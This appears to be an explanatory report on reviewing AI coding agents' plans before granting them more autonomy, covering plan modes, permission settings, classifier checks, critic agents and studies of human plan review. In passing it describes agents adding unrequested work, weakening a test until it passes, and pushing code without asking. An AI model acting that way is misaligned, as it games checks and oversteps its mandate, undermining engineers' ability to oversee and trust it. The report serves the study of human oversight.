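# Using reviewed plans to decide how much autonomy to give AI coding agents

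## Coding agents, plans and the decision to supervise less

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are examples, and some companies have built their own. An engineer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it, sometimes for hours. All three products can first write an implementation plan that sets out what the agent will change, in what order, and how it will check the result. An engineer then approves, corrects or rejects the plan before any code changes.

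The obvious reason to review a coding agent's plan is to catch misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. Some teams also treat a long run of good plans as a reason to supervise the agent less. People who reason this way can easily confuse three claims: that a plan was good, that the code was good, and that the next change will be good when nobody is checking. An approval is evidence that one engineer found one plan acceptable. Justifying unsupervised work takes several more steps, some of which depend on how the tools work.

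### One task, from request to release

OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes a small bug in an app's settings screen. A user turns on "Enable alerts" and clicks Save. The screen shows "Saved", but after a refresh the setting is off again. The engineer gives the agent these steps and tells it to leave the shape of the API unchanged, keep the fix minimal and, if feasible, add a regression test, which will fail if the bug returns.

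Coding agents work in a loop. Engineers at the Brazilian software company Zup describe theirs in *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026). A program around the language model collects the operating system, the working directory, the recent version history and the project's structure, and sends them to the model with the request and a list of tools. The model returns either text or a call to a tool, which might read a file, replace one string in a file with another, or run a shell command. The program runs the tool on the developer's machine and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model returns only text. Codex uses a similar loop. The loop doesn't require a plan, and by default Zup's model starts acting as soon as it receives the prompt. The company added a separate planning mode because developers with complex or high-stakes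 tasks wanted to check the strategy first.

A person can check the work at four points. An engineer reading the plan might notice that the agent intends to change the settings screen when the fault is in the code that stores the setting. Before each action, the tool can show a permission prompt, a request to approve one command or edit. Zup's approval mode shows one before every edit and shell command but not before reads. Once the code is finished, the engineer can read the diff, the list of lines added and removed, often in a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared codebase. At release, a team can hold the merged code back from users or roll it out in stages.

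Any of these checks can be missing or can happen without a person. OpenAI writes that Codex reviews every pull request at the company, so "reviewed" does not always mean that a human looked. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks actions in the engineer's place. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, this model by default blocks production deployments and the merging of pull requests that no human has approved. It allows the agent to push code straight to the repository's default branch, unless the content of the push breaks another rule or the repository itself prevents such pushes. On an unprotected repository, a change can therefore enter the main codebase without anyone having read its plan or its code.

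### Plan mode, step by step

Plan mode is a setting in which the agent may read and propose but may not edit until an engineer approves its plan. Google's *Plan Mode*, part of the documentation for Gemini CLI, sets out the order of events most explicitly. (Google announced in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* that Gemini CLI would stop serving consumer accounts on June 18, 2026. Enterprise licences and paid API keys keep it running, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026).)

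The engineer starts by pressing Shift+Tab or typing a command followed by the goal. The agent explores using only reading tools, opening files, searching the code and looking things up on the web. It reports what it found, may ask the engineer to choose between options, and waits for informal agreement before drafting anything. Then it writes the plan as a text file and presents it.

The engineer can approve the plan, cancel it, or send it back. To send it back, the engineer can type a comment, or open the file in an editor and delete a step, reorder the steps or write a question next to one of them. (Google's example is a reviewer asking why the plan does not use an existing logging class.) The agent revises the plan and presents it again until the engineer approves it, then leaves plan mode and starts to edit.

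The programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's plan mode in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) and found hidden instructions to write a plan that is concise enough to scan quickly, gives the paths of the critical files and includes only the recommended approach. So a reviewer who wants to know which alternatives the model considered and dropped has to ask.

Products handle comments on plans differently, and these small differences matter. Plannotator, an open-source tool that opens an agent's plan in a browser, has separate buttons for approving and for sending feedback. If the engineer writes comments and then clicks Approve, the comments do not become instructions to the agent. In Antigravity, Google's newer platform, agents publish their plans as documents that people can comment on, and Google presents the agent's ability to take in comments without stopping as an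 advantage. That is convenient, but a comment is a weaker check than an approval step, because the agent may have already coded the wrong step by the time the comment arrives.

When a script runs Gemini CLI in plan mode, no engineer reviews the plan. The tool automatically approves the exit from planning and switches to what Google calls YOLO mode, which carries out the steps without asking. A team that counts approved plans as evidence has to leave those runs out.

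### What approval unlocks

Approving a plan in Claude Code also changes the agent's permissions. The engineer can approve and continue in auto mode, approve and confirm each edit by hand, or keep planning. Either approval switches the whole session to the matching permission mode. In auto mode, edits to files in the working directory mostly go through unchecked, while the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews most shell commands and network access. If the engineer started the session with the option to bypass permission checks, the option to approve and continue turns off all further prompts. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, after finding that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

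The permission mode belongs to the session, so it stays in effect after the agent finishes the plan. If an engineer approves the plan for the settings bug and picks auto mode, the agent will also handle the next request in auto mode unless the engineer switches back. Someone who looks at that approval a month later cannot tell whether the engineer thought the plan was right or only wanted the prompts to stop. An engineer can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which elsewhere cycles through the modes, approves the plan at the approval prompt.

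Gemini CLI offers a similar choice between accepting edits automatically and accepting them one at a time, but it may also change the model. With automatic model selection on, it uses a "high-reasoning Pro model" for planning and, once the engineer approves the plan, switches to a faster model, Flash, for implementation. If the Pro model is unavailable, the tool plans with a faster model without notifying the user. Users can turn this routing off. When it is on, the engineer reviews one model's plan and delegates the coding to another, so a run of good plans is evidence only of how well the planning model works.

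In Amazon Kiro's *Planning agent*, the user first confirms that the plan looks good and then confirms the switch to implementation. The planner then passes the complete plan to an execution agent.

Codex seems to treat approving a plan and reducing supervision as separate decisions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, what the agent may do depends on a sandbox and an approval policy. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which limits access to files and the network. In the Auto preset, Codex edits files and runs commands in the working directory without asking, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. According to *Planning Mode in Practice*, a post on a personal blog (Vaughan, 2026), Codex executes a plan once the user accepts it, and still prompts the user whenever their existing setting requires it. If that is right, approving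 a plan in Codex starts the work but grants no new permissions.

### Whether anything holds the agent to the plan

The agent should not make edits before the plan is approved, and after that it should build what the plan describes. Vendors enforce the first rule, but their documentation describes no comparable enforcement of the second.

In Gemini CLI, a policy engine enforces the ban on edits during planning, so the agent can write only text files in the plans folder unless the user changes the rules. When Ronacher looked at Claude Code in December 2025, the tools for writing files were still available during planning, and as far as he could tell, only repeated instructions kept the model from using them. Anthropic has probably tightened this since. According to its current documentation, Claude Code blocks edits until approval, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has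 made bypassing available. Vaughan reports that Codex relies only on an instruction, which the model almost always follows, and he suggests using a throwaway branch for high-stakes work. OpenAI also offers a firmer, read-only mode.

Pinto and colleagues found that blocking an agent from deleting files achieved nothing while it had shell access, because it could still delete them with a shell command. A ban on editing is likewise effective only if the rules on shell commands also prevent edits.

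After the engineer approves the plan, Claude Code reads the plan file back in and works from it, according to Ronacher. The plan therefore reaches the model as text, with the same standing as any other instruction. Anthropic says the classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, and publishes a list of what it blocks by default. The list has dozens of entries, including force pushes and disabling automated checks, but it doesn't include departing from an approved plan. Ordinary edits in the working directory never reach the classifier anyway. If the plan for the settings bug named two files and the agent edited a third, those rules would not stop it.

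An engineer can enforce parts of a plan. If they tell Claude Code not to push, the classifier treats that as a reason to block pushes, although the instruction can be lost when the tool condenses a long conversation. A deny rule is firmer and blocks in every mode. But deny rules apply to kinds of action, and it is hard to see how one could express "reuse the existing storage function instead of writing a new one", which is the sort of thing engineers approve plans for.

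People therefore have to do the comparing. Plannotator's documentation recommends telling the agent to stop and return for review if it finds that the plan cannot work, treating the changed plan as a new proposal, and checking the final diff against the plan. Researchers have measured how closely agents follow a plan when nothing forces them to, which they call plan adherence or plan compliance.

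### How much to rely on an agent, and in what role

The terms used to discuss supervising less are older than coding agents. *Trust in Automation*, by John Lee and Katrina See (2004), describes trust as calibrated when it matches what the automated system can actually do. People who over-trust a system rely on it where it fails, while people who under-trust it redo or double-check work it would have got right. Trust in a coding agent has to match its ability at the task at hand, because an agent can be reliable at adding a field to a form and unreliable at migrating a database. An engineer who skips the review in both cases may have calibrated trust in the agent for the form but over-trust it with the database.

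People supervise agents less over time. At Zup, developers started in approval mode and moved to autonomous mode as their confidence grew, at their own pace and without any rule. Pinto and colleagues count this as a success for adoption, and it may be one. But they give no figures on how many developers switched or whether confidence rose with the agent's reliability, so the developers may have judged the agent's reliability well or simply grown used to it. The paper leaves open whether task complexity, past success rate and the reversibility of an action could set the level of oversight instead of a developer's feeling.

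"Less supervision" also needs a scale. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so the user of a very capable agent can still decide everything. For coding agents, the roles are roughly as follows.

| Role of the user | Division of labour | In a coding agent |
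| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The user directs and decides; the agent helps on request | An engineer asks for one test for one function |
| Collaborator | User and agent both plan and both do the work | An engineer rewrites steps of the plan and codes some of them |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks which of two designs to use |
| Approver | The agent works alone and seeks consent at risky or agreed points | An engineer answers occasional permission prompts |
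| Observer | The agent works alone; the user watches and can stop it | An engineer reads the log of a run with no prompts |

An engineer can move through several of these roles in one session. During planning, the engineer is a consultant or a collaborator. Clicking "approve" can then make them an approver or an observer for the rest of the task. A team that stops reviewing plans for some class of tasks makes that shift permanent for those tasks.

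Supervising an agent less changes what counts as good evidence for trusting it. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish assistive trust, where the human remains the main decision-maker, from delegated trust, where the agent is responsible for changing code or running tools itself. Their example is a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, what matters is that it is correct and suits the surrounding code. This optimistically assumes that the developer will notice if it doesn't. If the agent commits the same patch without review, correctness still matters, but so does how bad a failure would be and how soon anyone would notice, since a subtly wrong patch may stay hidden until it breaks in production. Consistency matters too, because the same agent will make the next decision alone.

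The paper is conceptual and reports no tests, but its distinction between assistive and delegated trust shows a gap in the practice. A team collects its record of plans under assistive trust, with an engineer reading and correcting each one, and then uses that record to justify delegated trust. V and colleagues would ask for different evidence for delegated trust, such as a log of what the agent did without review, or a way to roll back any change it merged. They also describe a developer who approves an architecture once and never rereads it while another agent builds on it. The developer still depends on that architecture, through code that someone else's model wrote. An engineer who approves a plan in Gemini CLI with automatic routing on is in much the same position.

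### The argument in four links

The case for supervising an agent less because its plans have been good depends on four assumptions, any one of which can be false even if the other three are true.

1. Reviewers can tell good plans from bad ones. If engineers approve nearly everything, or miss a wrong assumption in a well-written plan, a hundred approvals are weak evidence about the plans.
2. Agents build what they planned. The plan for the settings bug may correctly locate the fault in the storage code, and the agent may still end up weakening the test until it passes. Even an agent that follows every step can make a coding mistake that no plan would show, so a good plan never settles whether the code was good.
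3. Past results predict later ones. The vendor may replace the model, or the team may move the agent from settings screens to payments. The old record stays accurate and no longer describes the work.
4. Behaviour under review predicts behaviour without it. Suppose the engineer corrected one plan in five before approving it. The good code then came from the agent and the engineer together, and the team is proposing to remove the engineer.

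## How engineers review a plan before code is written

An engineer reviewing a plan has no new code to run, so they can only compare the plan with the request and the existing codebase. Published checklists for this overlap a good deal. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) treats a plan as ready for approval when it identifies eight things, including what the change will leave alone, which decisions a person still has to make, and how to recover if something goes wrong. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) writes its plans in seven fixed sections, the last of which covers risks.

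Real plans often cover less. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 GitHub repositories and found 85 saved plan files. Of these, 54 had a section on implementation steps, 46 on the files to change, and 40 on testing. The researchers sorted the sections into nine categories, none of them specifically for rollback or security, though a plan may mention either under another heading. The sample is narrow, since 66 of the 85 plans come from one Salesforce repository, where one developer contributed nearly all of them. But a reviewer who follows the sections of a plan like these may never consider how to undo the change.

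### What to check, and why

A full review covers the interpretation of the request, the affected files and interfaces, fit with the existing design, data changes and rollback, security, tests that could fail, scope, and unstated assumptions.

Reviewers first check whether the agent understood the request, because later checks may not reveal a misunderstanding. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, an account of work at Salesforce, Nakul Pandey describes a hypothetical agent that misreads an ambiguous requirement early on, then writes code and tests that both agree with the misreading. The tests pass, a reviewer approves the diff, and the team discovers the mistake after the merge.

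Next, the reviewer asks whether the plan lists every place that has to change, since agents tend to find only the obvious one. *Harness Handbook* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a request to make an agent mark its task complete three times, instead of twice, before grading. The obvious edit is in the main loop, but the code that sets the completion flag at startup and the code that clears it before each run also had to change. The reviewer also checks interfaces, because code elsewhere may depend on the behaviour that is about to change and can break without anyone editing it.

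Reviewers check that a plan fits the existing design because an agent may write a new function where the codebase already has one. At Salesforce, an agent that proposes adding a utility has to show whether one already exists, which components it will extend and what evidence in the repository supports each step. A reviewer can then check the cited files. The developer Boris Tane gives his agent code from a project that solves the problem well before it writes a plan. He asks for a plan that adapts this code, then annotates the plan.

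A database migration, a script that changes a database's structure, needs a separate check because engineers can usually restore old code in minutes but may not be able to restore data that the migration deleted or overwrote. To check security, the reviewer asks who will be able to do something new after the change and who will keep access they should have lost. Tests often miss these problems because they mostly confirm that permitted users succeed.

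A planned test is useful only if it would fail when the code is wrong. Pandey's team confirms that each new test fails for the expected reason before the agent writes the code. A reviewer who has only the plan can still ask which mistake each test would catch.

Reviewers need to check a plan's scope because agents add unrequested work. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers, and eight said agents might do more than they asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unneeded packages. If the plan lists what the agent must leave alone, the reviewer can check any extra work against that list.

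Engineers must also review the plan's assumptions. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* shows that its coding agent Jules lists some of them with each plan, but the dangerous ones are those it doesn't list. Pandey's distinction between lookup and judgment helps determine who should resolve an assumption. The agent should look up whether a function exists and cite the answer, but a person has to decide what the product should do when the request is incomplete. The first version of the Salesforce workflow sent nearly every open question to an engineer, who ended up doing the agents' searching.

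### A worked example: expiry dates for API keys

Suppose a company lets customers use its service through API keys, which are long passwords that customers' programs send with each request. An engineer gives a coding agent this task: "Let customers give an API key an optional expiry date. After that date the key should stop working." The agent returns a plan.

1. Add an `expires_at` column to the `api_keys` table with a database migration. The column may be empty.
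2. Accept an expiry date in the settings form and in the code that creates keys.
3. When a request arrives, look up its key and accept it only if `expires_at > now()`. Otherwise return the usual "401 Unauthorized" error.
4. Email customers a week before a key expires.
5. Add two tests: a key dated tomorrow works, and a key dated yesterday does not. Run the full test suite.

The plan is short and orderly, and it names the right table, but the reviewer sends it back with six comments. A "blocker" marks a problem that would do serious harm if the agent built the plan as written. A "major" comment needs an answer before approval, and a "minor" one needs a small correction but no second review.

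| Step | Review comment | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Existing keys have no date. In SQL, comparing an empty value with the current time never gives "true", so every existing key would stop working on release. No date has to mean "never expires". | Blocker |
| 3 | The service keeps successful key lookups in a cache for ten minutes, and the plan leaves the cache out. An expired key could go on working for ten minutes. | Major |
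| 1 | How do we undo this? Dropping the column deletes the dates customers chose. Restoring the old code brings expired keys back to life. | Major |
| 5 | Both tests use keys with dates, so both pass even with the fault in step 3. | Major |
| 2 | Does a key expire at the start or the end of the chosen day, and in whose time zone? Ask the product manager. | Minor |
| 4 | Nobody asked for emails. Remove. | Minor |

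The full test suite might catch the blocker if an older test happens to look up an undated key in a real database. The reviewer shouldn't rely on that, because an agent that sees the test fail could make it pass by adding dates to the test keys.

The product manager chooses the end of the day in the customer's time zone, and the agent revises the plan.

1. Add an `expires_at` column and leave it empty for existing keys. Run the migration before releasing the new code. To undo the release, restore the old code, keep the column, and run a script that revokes keys as their dates pass, because the old code will ignore the dates.
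2. Accept an optional date in the form and in the code that creates keys. Store it as the end of that day in the customer's time zone.
3. Accept a key if `expires_at` is empty or later than now.
4. Store the expiry date with each cached lookup and check it on every request.
5. Test an undated key, a key with a future date, a key with a past date, and a key that expires while it is in the cache. Rehearse the undo on a copy of the database.

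The verdict reads: "Version 1 returned, with one blocker, three major comments and two minor. Version 2 approved, nothing open." If the team recorded only "approved", it would have no record that the agent's original plan would have locked out every existing customer.

Some of these faults are much easier to find than others. Anyone who knows how SQL treats empty values can see the blocker in step 3. But nothing in the plan points to the cache, so only a reviewer who knows the system or searches the code for every place that reads a key will notice that the plan omits it.

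### Why developers put so much effort into planning

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the South Korean university KAIST, observed 19 experienced developers supervising coding agents. Each developer worked on a task from their own project for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers compared the results with Sheridan's older account of how people supervise automated systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. They needed seven stages to describe how developers supervise coding agents, rather than Sheridan's five (plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn).

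| Stage | What the developer does |
| --- | --- |
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits, the success criteria and an approach, and revises them, often with the agent's help |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as it works |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else |
| Review | Checks the finished work by reading the diff, running tests or trying the feature |
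| Teach | Prompts the agent again to correct what the review turned up |
| Manual Fix | Makes the correction by hand |
| Update Assets | Sometimes writes lessons into files that guide later tasks |

In this report, plan review is part of the Plan stage, since "Review" means examining finished work. In Sheridan's account, the supervisor first decides what to do and then translates the decision into commands for the machine. With a coding agent, the written plan is both the decision and the commands, so a mistake in it reaches the agent without a translation step at which somebody might notice it.

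The researchers then used the seven stages to analyse 102 Reddit threads, with 12,912 comments, from the summer of 2026. Developers there said they worked hard on plans because a good one let them stop watching the agent and do something else, and meant fewer rounds of correction. They also said that writing the plan made them work out how the feature should behave before the agent built it. They listed what the agent must not touch, named the files it could edit, and defined "done" in advance, for instance as one test passing with no changes outside one file.

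These are reports of what developers believe works. Some make large claims, such as one developer's that plans let agents run "for days without interruption", and the researchers had no way to check them. The researchers also chose the threads with the most talk about supervision, so people who plan casually hardly appear. Even in this group, planning had not replaced checking. In the 30 threads they coded first, the researchers marked 204 passages about planning and 366 about reviewing finished work. Park and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether more planning effort reduces later correction.

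Huang and colleagues had found a similar reliance on planning a year earlier. They studied experienced developers between August and October 2025, observing 13 and surveying 99. Eleven of the 13 used plans to control the design of the software, and the other two were only debugging. But eight of the eleven wrote the plan themselves, one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it, and only two started from an agent's draft. Two developers had plans of more than 70 steps, and neither let the agent carry out more than six at once.

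In the survey, 28 respondents considered agents suitable for following a well-defined plan and two did not. For high-level planning, such as the architecture of a project, 13 considered them suitable and 23 did not. For planning a single feature, six did and three did not, which is too few answers to conclude much. So these developers trusted agents more to follow a plan than to write one, but a team that treats approved plans as evidence about its agent is relying on the agent's planning. The answers are about models from 2025, and today's probably plan better. Huang and colleagues recruited through AI-related repositories, with a response rate of 6%, so the doubts come from people who mostly liked the tools.

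### Review by other agents

Reading plans takes time, and many teams now give the first reading to another agent. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), a critic agent compares the design and the plan with the specification and a checklist of features, and the planning agent revises them. Some questions go to a human operator with suggested answers, and the operator's decision becomes part of the plan. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a stricter routine. A reviewer agent assesses the plan, including its security and how easily the team can test it, and a critic agent takes part in every round. Both start each round with no memory of the previous one. The main agent may not write code until all three agree, and the routine is then repeated on the code.

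At Salesforce, a "Skeptic Agent" looks for dependencies that don't exist, vague integration steps, needless abstractions and missing tests. Pandey reports that the workflow needed no human input on one task and interrupted a person only once on another, a control for removing or changing a link to a data field. The person had to decide whether removing the link should clear the whole value or keep the fixed part of it, a question that searching the code could not answer.

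Google uses an automated critic to review plans that no person will read. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) credits the critic with a 9.5% reduction in task failures in Jules. The figure is Google's own, and if it is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%, which is useful but leaves most of the failures.

Agents that share a model may also share its blind spots, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that a plan is sound. Some of the developers in the Reddit threads studied by Park and colleagues therefore have one company's model criticise another's plan until the two agree. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who does this by hand for tricky features. He gives the written specification to a second model, reads its ideas, and passes on only those he finds useful.

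A developer writing on TechTrenches described how two AI agents reviewed the plan for a chat feature redesign before any code was written. One agent checked architecture and security, and the other checked coding conventions. The first pass found eight faults, and a fresh second pass found four more. The twelve faults included a width change that would have affected every user, a component in the wrong layer of the architecture, and a dialog box that duplicated an existing one. These numbers come from one person's report, with no comparison group.

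After implementation, the same developer counted 32 corrections across all 17 pull requests in the account. That count can't be compared directly with the 12 faults found in plan review, which come from the chat redesign alone. The 32 also include faults in merging and in process, and plan review would not have stopped the agent from twice pushing code without asking. A fairer comparison is within the redesign, where plan review and code review each found 12 faults. The code review found seven in its first round, five across the next two, and none in the fourth.

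The most serious fault in the account was in another task, which connected the chat to a language model. The reviewing agents had found 18 faults in that plan, and the coding agent had fixed them all before approval. The code it then wrote still let any user write into any other user's chat by changing an identifier in the request. Another instance of the same model caught this in code review. In another case, both reviewing agents defended a rule that hid the copy button from logged-out visitors, until the developer pointed out that copying text changes nothing on the server. The developer writes that most plans are still missing something after the agents have approved them.

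### Scoring a plan with a language model

A reviewing model can return a score instead of comments, which lets researchers compare hundreds of plans. The score should measure the plan and not what happened afterwards. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the judging model sees the goal, the available tools and the first written plan, but none of the agent's actions or results, so a bad plan can't score higher because it happened to work out. The model is instructed to decide whether the plan was a good strategy when the agent wrote it. The researchers also avoid having a model judge its own plans, and they don't pool scores from different judges. A team that scores plans over many months would also need to keep different judges' scores separate, because otherwise an improvement might only mean that the judge had changed.

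Wang and colleagues address another problem, that a judge who reads the plan first may accept its list of files as complete. They tested whether a generated guide to a codebase, the "handbook" of their title, helps an agent plan changes to it. They wrote 60 requests for changes to two open-source coding agents, Codex and the much smaller Terminus-2. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, planned each change with and without the handbook, and a judge assessed the plans in two steps.

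1. Before it sees any plan, the judge reads the request and the original source code and writes an answer key. The key lists the places a correct solution has to find and the ones a planner could easily miss.
2. It then scores each plan against the key from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, for localization (whether the plan finds the right places), scope control and reasoning.

Localization counts for half of the total score, and scope and reasoning for a quarter each. The total is then converted to a scale of 100. A plan that scores 3 for localization, 5 for scope and 4 for reasoning would get 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.75 out of 5, or 75 out of 100. A plan beats another if its total is at least three points higher. A half-point lead in localization alone adds five points to the total, which is enough to win, but the same lead in scope adds only 2.5, so the plans tie.

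Three models judged the plans. On Terminus-2, they preferred the plan made with the handbook in 45.6% of comparisons and the other plan in 26.7%, and the rest were ties. On Codex, the figures were 38.3% and 28.3%. One of the judges was the model that had written the plans, though all three favoured the handbook on both codebases. The judges did not grade the resulting code, so the scores reflect only the quality of the plans.

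The method also depends on the answer key. If the judge overlooks the cache in the API-key example, a plan that omits the cache gets full marks for localization. Wang and colleagues also compared the plans with reference plans written by two stronger models, and the results suggest how much the choice of reference could matter. On Codex, the plans made without the handbook shared no files with Opus 4.8's reference in 37% of requests, but with GPT-5.5's reference this happened in only 21%.

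An engineer can use the first step without any scoring. Before opening the plan, they list the files and systems they expect the change to affect, then compare their list with the plan's. In the API-key example, a reviewer who had listed every place that reads a key would have had a good chance of noticing the cache.

### Whether to review intentions or results

Some people who build and use coding agents think the plan is the wrong thing to review. The agent writes it before running any tests or finding awkward dependencies, so the plan is partly guesswork, and it is usually worded more confidently than it should be. Engineers have long judged each other's work by its results, including the diff, the tests, what broke and how the author fixed it. On this view, a reviewer should let the agent try the task and then read an account of what it did and why.

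Reviewing a plan is unlikely to catch errors in the details of the code, because plans rarely go into them. In the TechTrenches account, for example, the code that received the language model's replies stripped out too much whitespace and broke the formatting.

Engineers usually give cost as the reason for reviewing a plan before code is written. One practitioner quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* reviews the plan because his requests are vague, and he wants to catch a wrong direction before the agent does a lot of work and uses many tokens (the units in which AI companies bill for model use). Another finds code much easier to review when it started from his own specification. Pandey's reason is that a finished diff doesn't show which assumptions the agent made, so the reviewer has to reconstruct them, and tests built on the same assumptions won't help.

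The argument that mistakes are easier to fix in a plan than in code is weaker than it used to be for small changes. If an agent can build a form field in five minutes, an engineer may lose less time by looking at the result and throwing it away than by reading a plan. The argument is still strong when a mistake would be hard to undo or the diff would be too large to read closely. In the API-key example, correcting the plan took a few words, while releasing the mistake would have cut off every customer. Abubakar and colleagues suggest testing the argument in the Salesforce repository that supplied most of their plans, by comparing how often engineers later reverted changes with and without a plan, allowing for the author and the size of the change.

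## How often reviewers catch a bad plan

A team needs to know how often its plan reviewers approve faulty plans and how often they reject sound ones. Neither rate is enough by itself, because a reviewer can avoid one error entirely by approving everything, or the other by rejecting everything. If reviewers approve 90% of sound plans and 30% of faulty ones, an approval is good evidence that a plan was sound. If they approve 90% of both, the team learns nothing about its agent from their approvals, however many there are.

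To measure these two error rates, researchers have to know a plan's faults before they show it to people. They have done this with plans for everyday errands, robot puzzles and writing tasks, but apparently not yet with engineers reviewing coding plans.

### Faulty plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people who take part in an AI assistant's planning get better at knowing when to trust it. The 248 participants, recruited through the site Prolific, each worked through six tasks in a simulation. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. The plans for three of the six tasks had faults.

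The researchers split the participants into four groups. One group could change nothing, one could edit the plan, one could correct the assistant's actions as it carried out the plan, and one could do both. For each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome.

The 127 people who could not edit give the clearest measure of error, because they all judged the same plans. The table combines the published figures for their two groups, except in the last column, which covers only the group that could change nothing.

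| Task | Fault in the plan | Participants who distrusted it | Correct results with nobody stepping in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 16% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 16% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | A step for which the assistant had no tool | 6% | 44% |
| Set alarms | None | 5% | 95% |
| Book flights | None | 14% | 98% |
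| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 19% | 6% |

On average, participants distrusted about 13% of the faulty plans and about 13% of the sound ones, so their trust didn't indicate which plans had faults. The plan they distrusted most, for the trip to Japan, was sound. However, they were right to doubt the outcome, because the assistant usually went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

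"Faulty" is a strict label here, because the assistant usually paid the credit card bill correctly despite the missing step, so trusting that plan was not foolish. But the currency plan failed every time in these two groups, and 84% of participants still trusted it. The three faulty plans were also for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should, if anything, have made participants more suspicious.

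Letting people edit the plans did not improve their judgement. In every group, participants were right about whether to trust a plan roughly half the time. Their edits helped a little with the currency plan, which went from never working to working in about one case in eight. But the edits made all three sound plans worse on average, and correct results for the alarm task fell from about 92% to 79%. Correcting the assistant during execution worked better on the trip to Japan, raising the success rate from 6% to 23%, but it made no significant difference on most tasks. People who took part in the planning found the work more demanding and were less confident in the plans.

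The damage to the sound plans matters for coding too. A reviewer who mistakenly corrects a sound plan wastes a little time and can also introduce a fault that the agent would not have made. The record will then wrongly show that the reviewer improved a bad plan.

### Why the faulty plans looked fine

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan listed both transactions with the right amounts and included checks that each had gone through. But it put them under a single main step, and the assistant could perform only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The researchers had explained this rule in a tutorial, and the interface had a button for splitting a step in two. Across all six tasks, participants used that button 126 times and the delete button 394 times.

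The other two faults are similar. For the credit card, the user had given only the last five digits, and the plan had no step to look up the rest. The plan for the TV repair ended with a helpful-sounding step to notify the user, but the assistant had no tool for sending notifications. In the run the researchers printed, the assistant submitted the repair request a second time instead.

He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they were plausible. All of them had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." A language model can write a faulty plan as fluently as a sound one, so a reader who judges a plan by its writing will approve both. Comparing the plan with the request doesn't help much either, because the plan covers most of it. To see these faults, participants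 had to compare the plan with the tools that would carry it out. The missing cache in the API-key example is the same sort of fault.

An engineer reviewing a coding plan has advantages over these participants. The engineer knows the system, can search the code, and will have to work with the resulting code, whereas He and colleagues paid participants a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and current models probably write fewer faulty plans, but I don't expect the remaining faults to be easier to see.

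### Explanations, revisions and prompts to think

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to each accept or reject eight plans for puzzles in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Two plans came from a conventional search program that is always right, and six came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, half of whose plans were wrong. Before deciding, participants read an explanation for two of the GPT-4o plans and had the model revise another two.

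Participants judged 76% of the plain GPT-4o plans correctly and 88% of those with an explanation, a statistically significant improvement. But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan worked and, if not, what was wrong, for example that the robot never moved ball 4. So the experiment shows that people judge plans better when a reliable source points out the fault. A coding agent justifying its own plan is not a reliable source, because it may be just as persuasive when the plan is wrong.

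Revision had the opposite result. Participants picked one of two lines in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote everything from there, with no guarantee that the new version was correct. They then judged only 69% of the plans correctly, yet trust in the planner was higher than with the plain version (4.45 versus 3.85 on a seven-point scale). With 30 participants, neither difference was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence at most. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a planner has corrected its mistakes when it revises a plan, and so read the new version less critically.

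If that is right, it matters for plan mode, where reviewers normally correct a plan by sending it back. Each addition to the second API-key plan could introduce new mistakes, and the reviewer had already decided what was wrong with the plan before reaching the additions.

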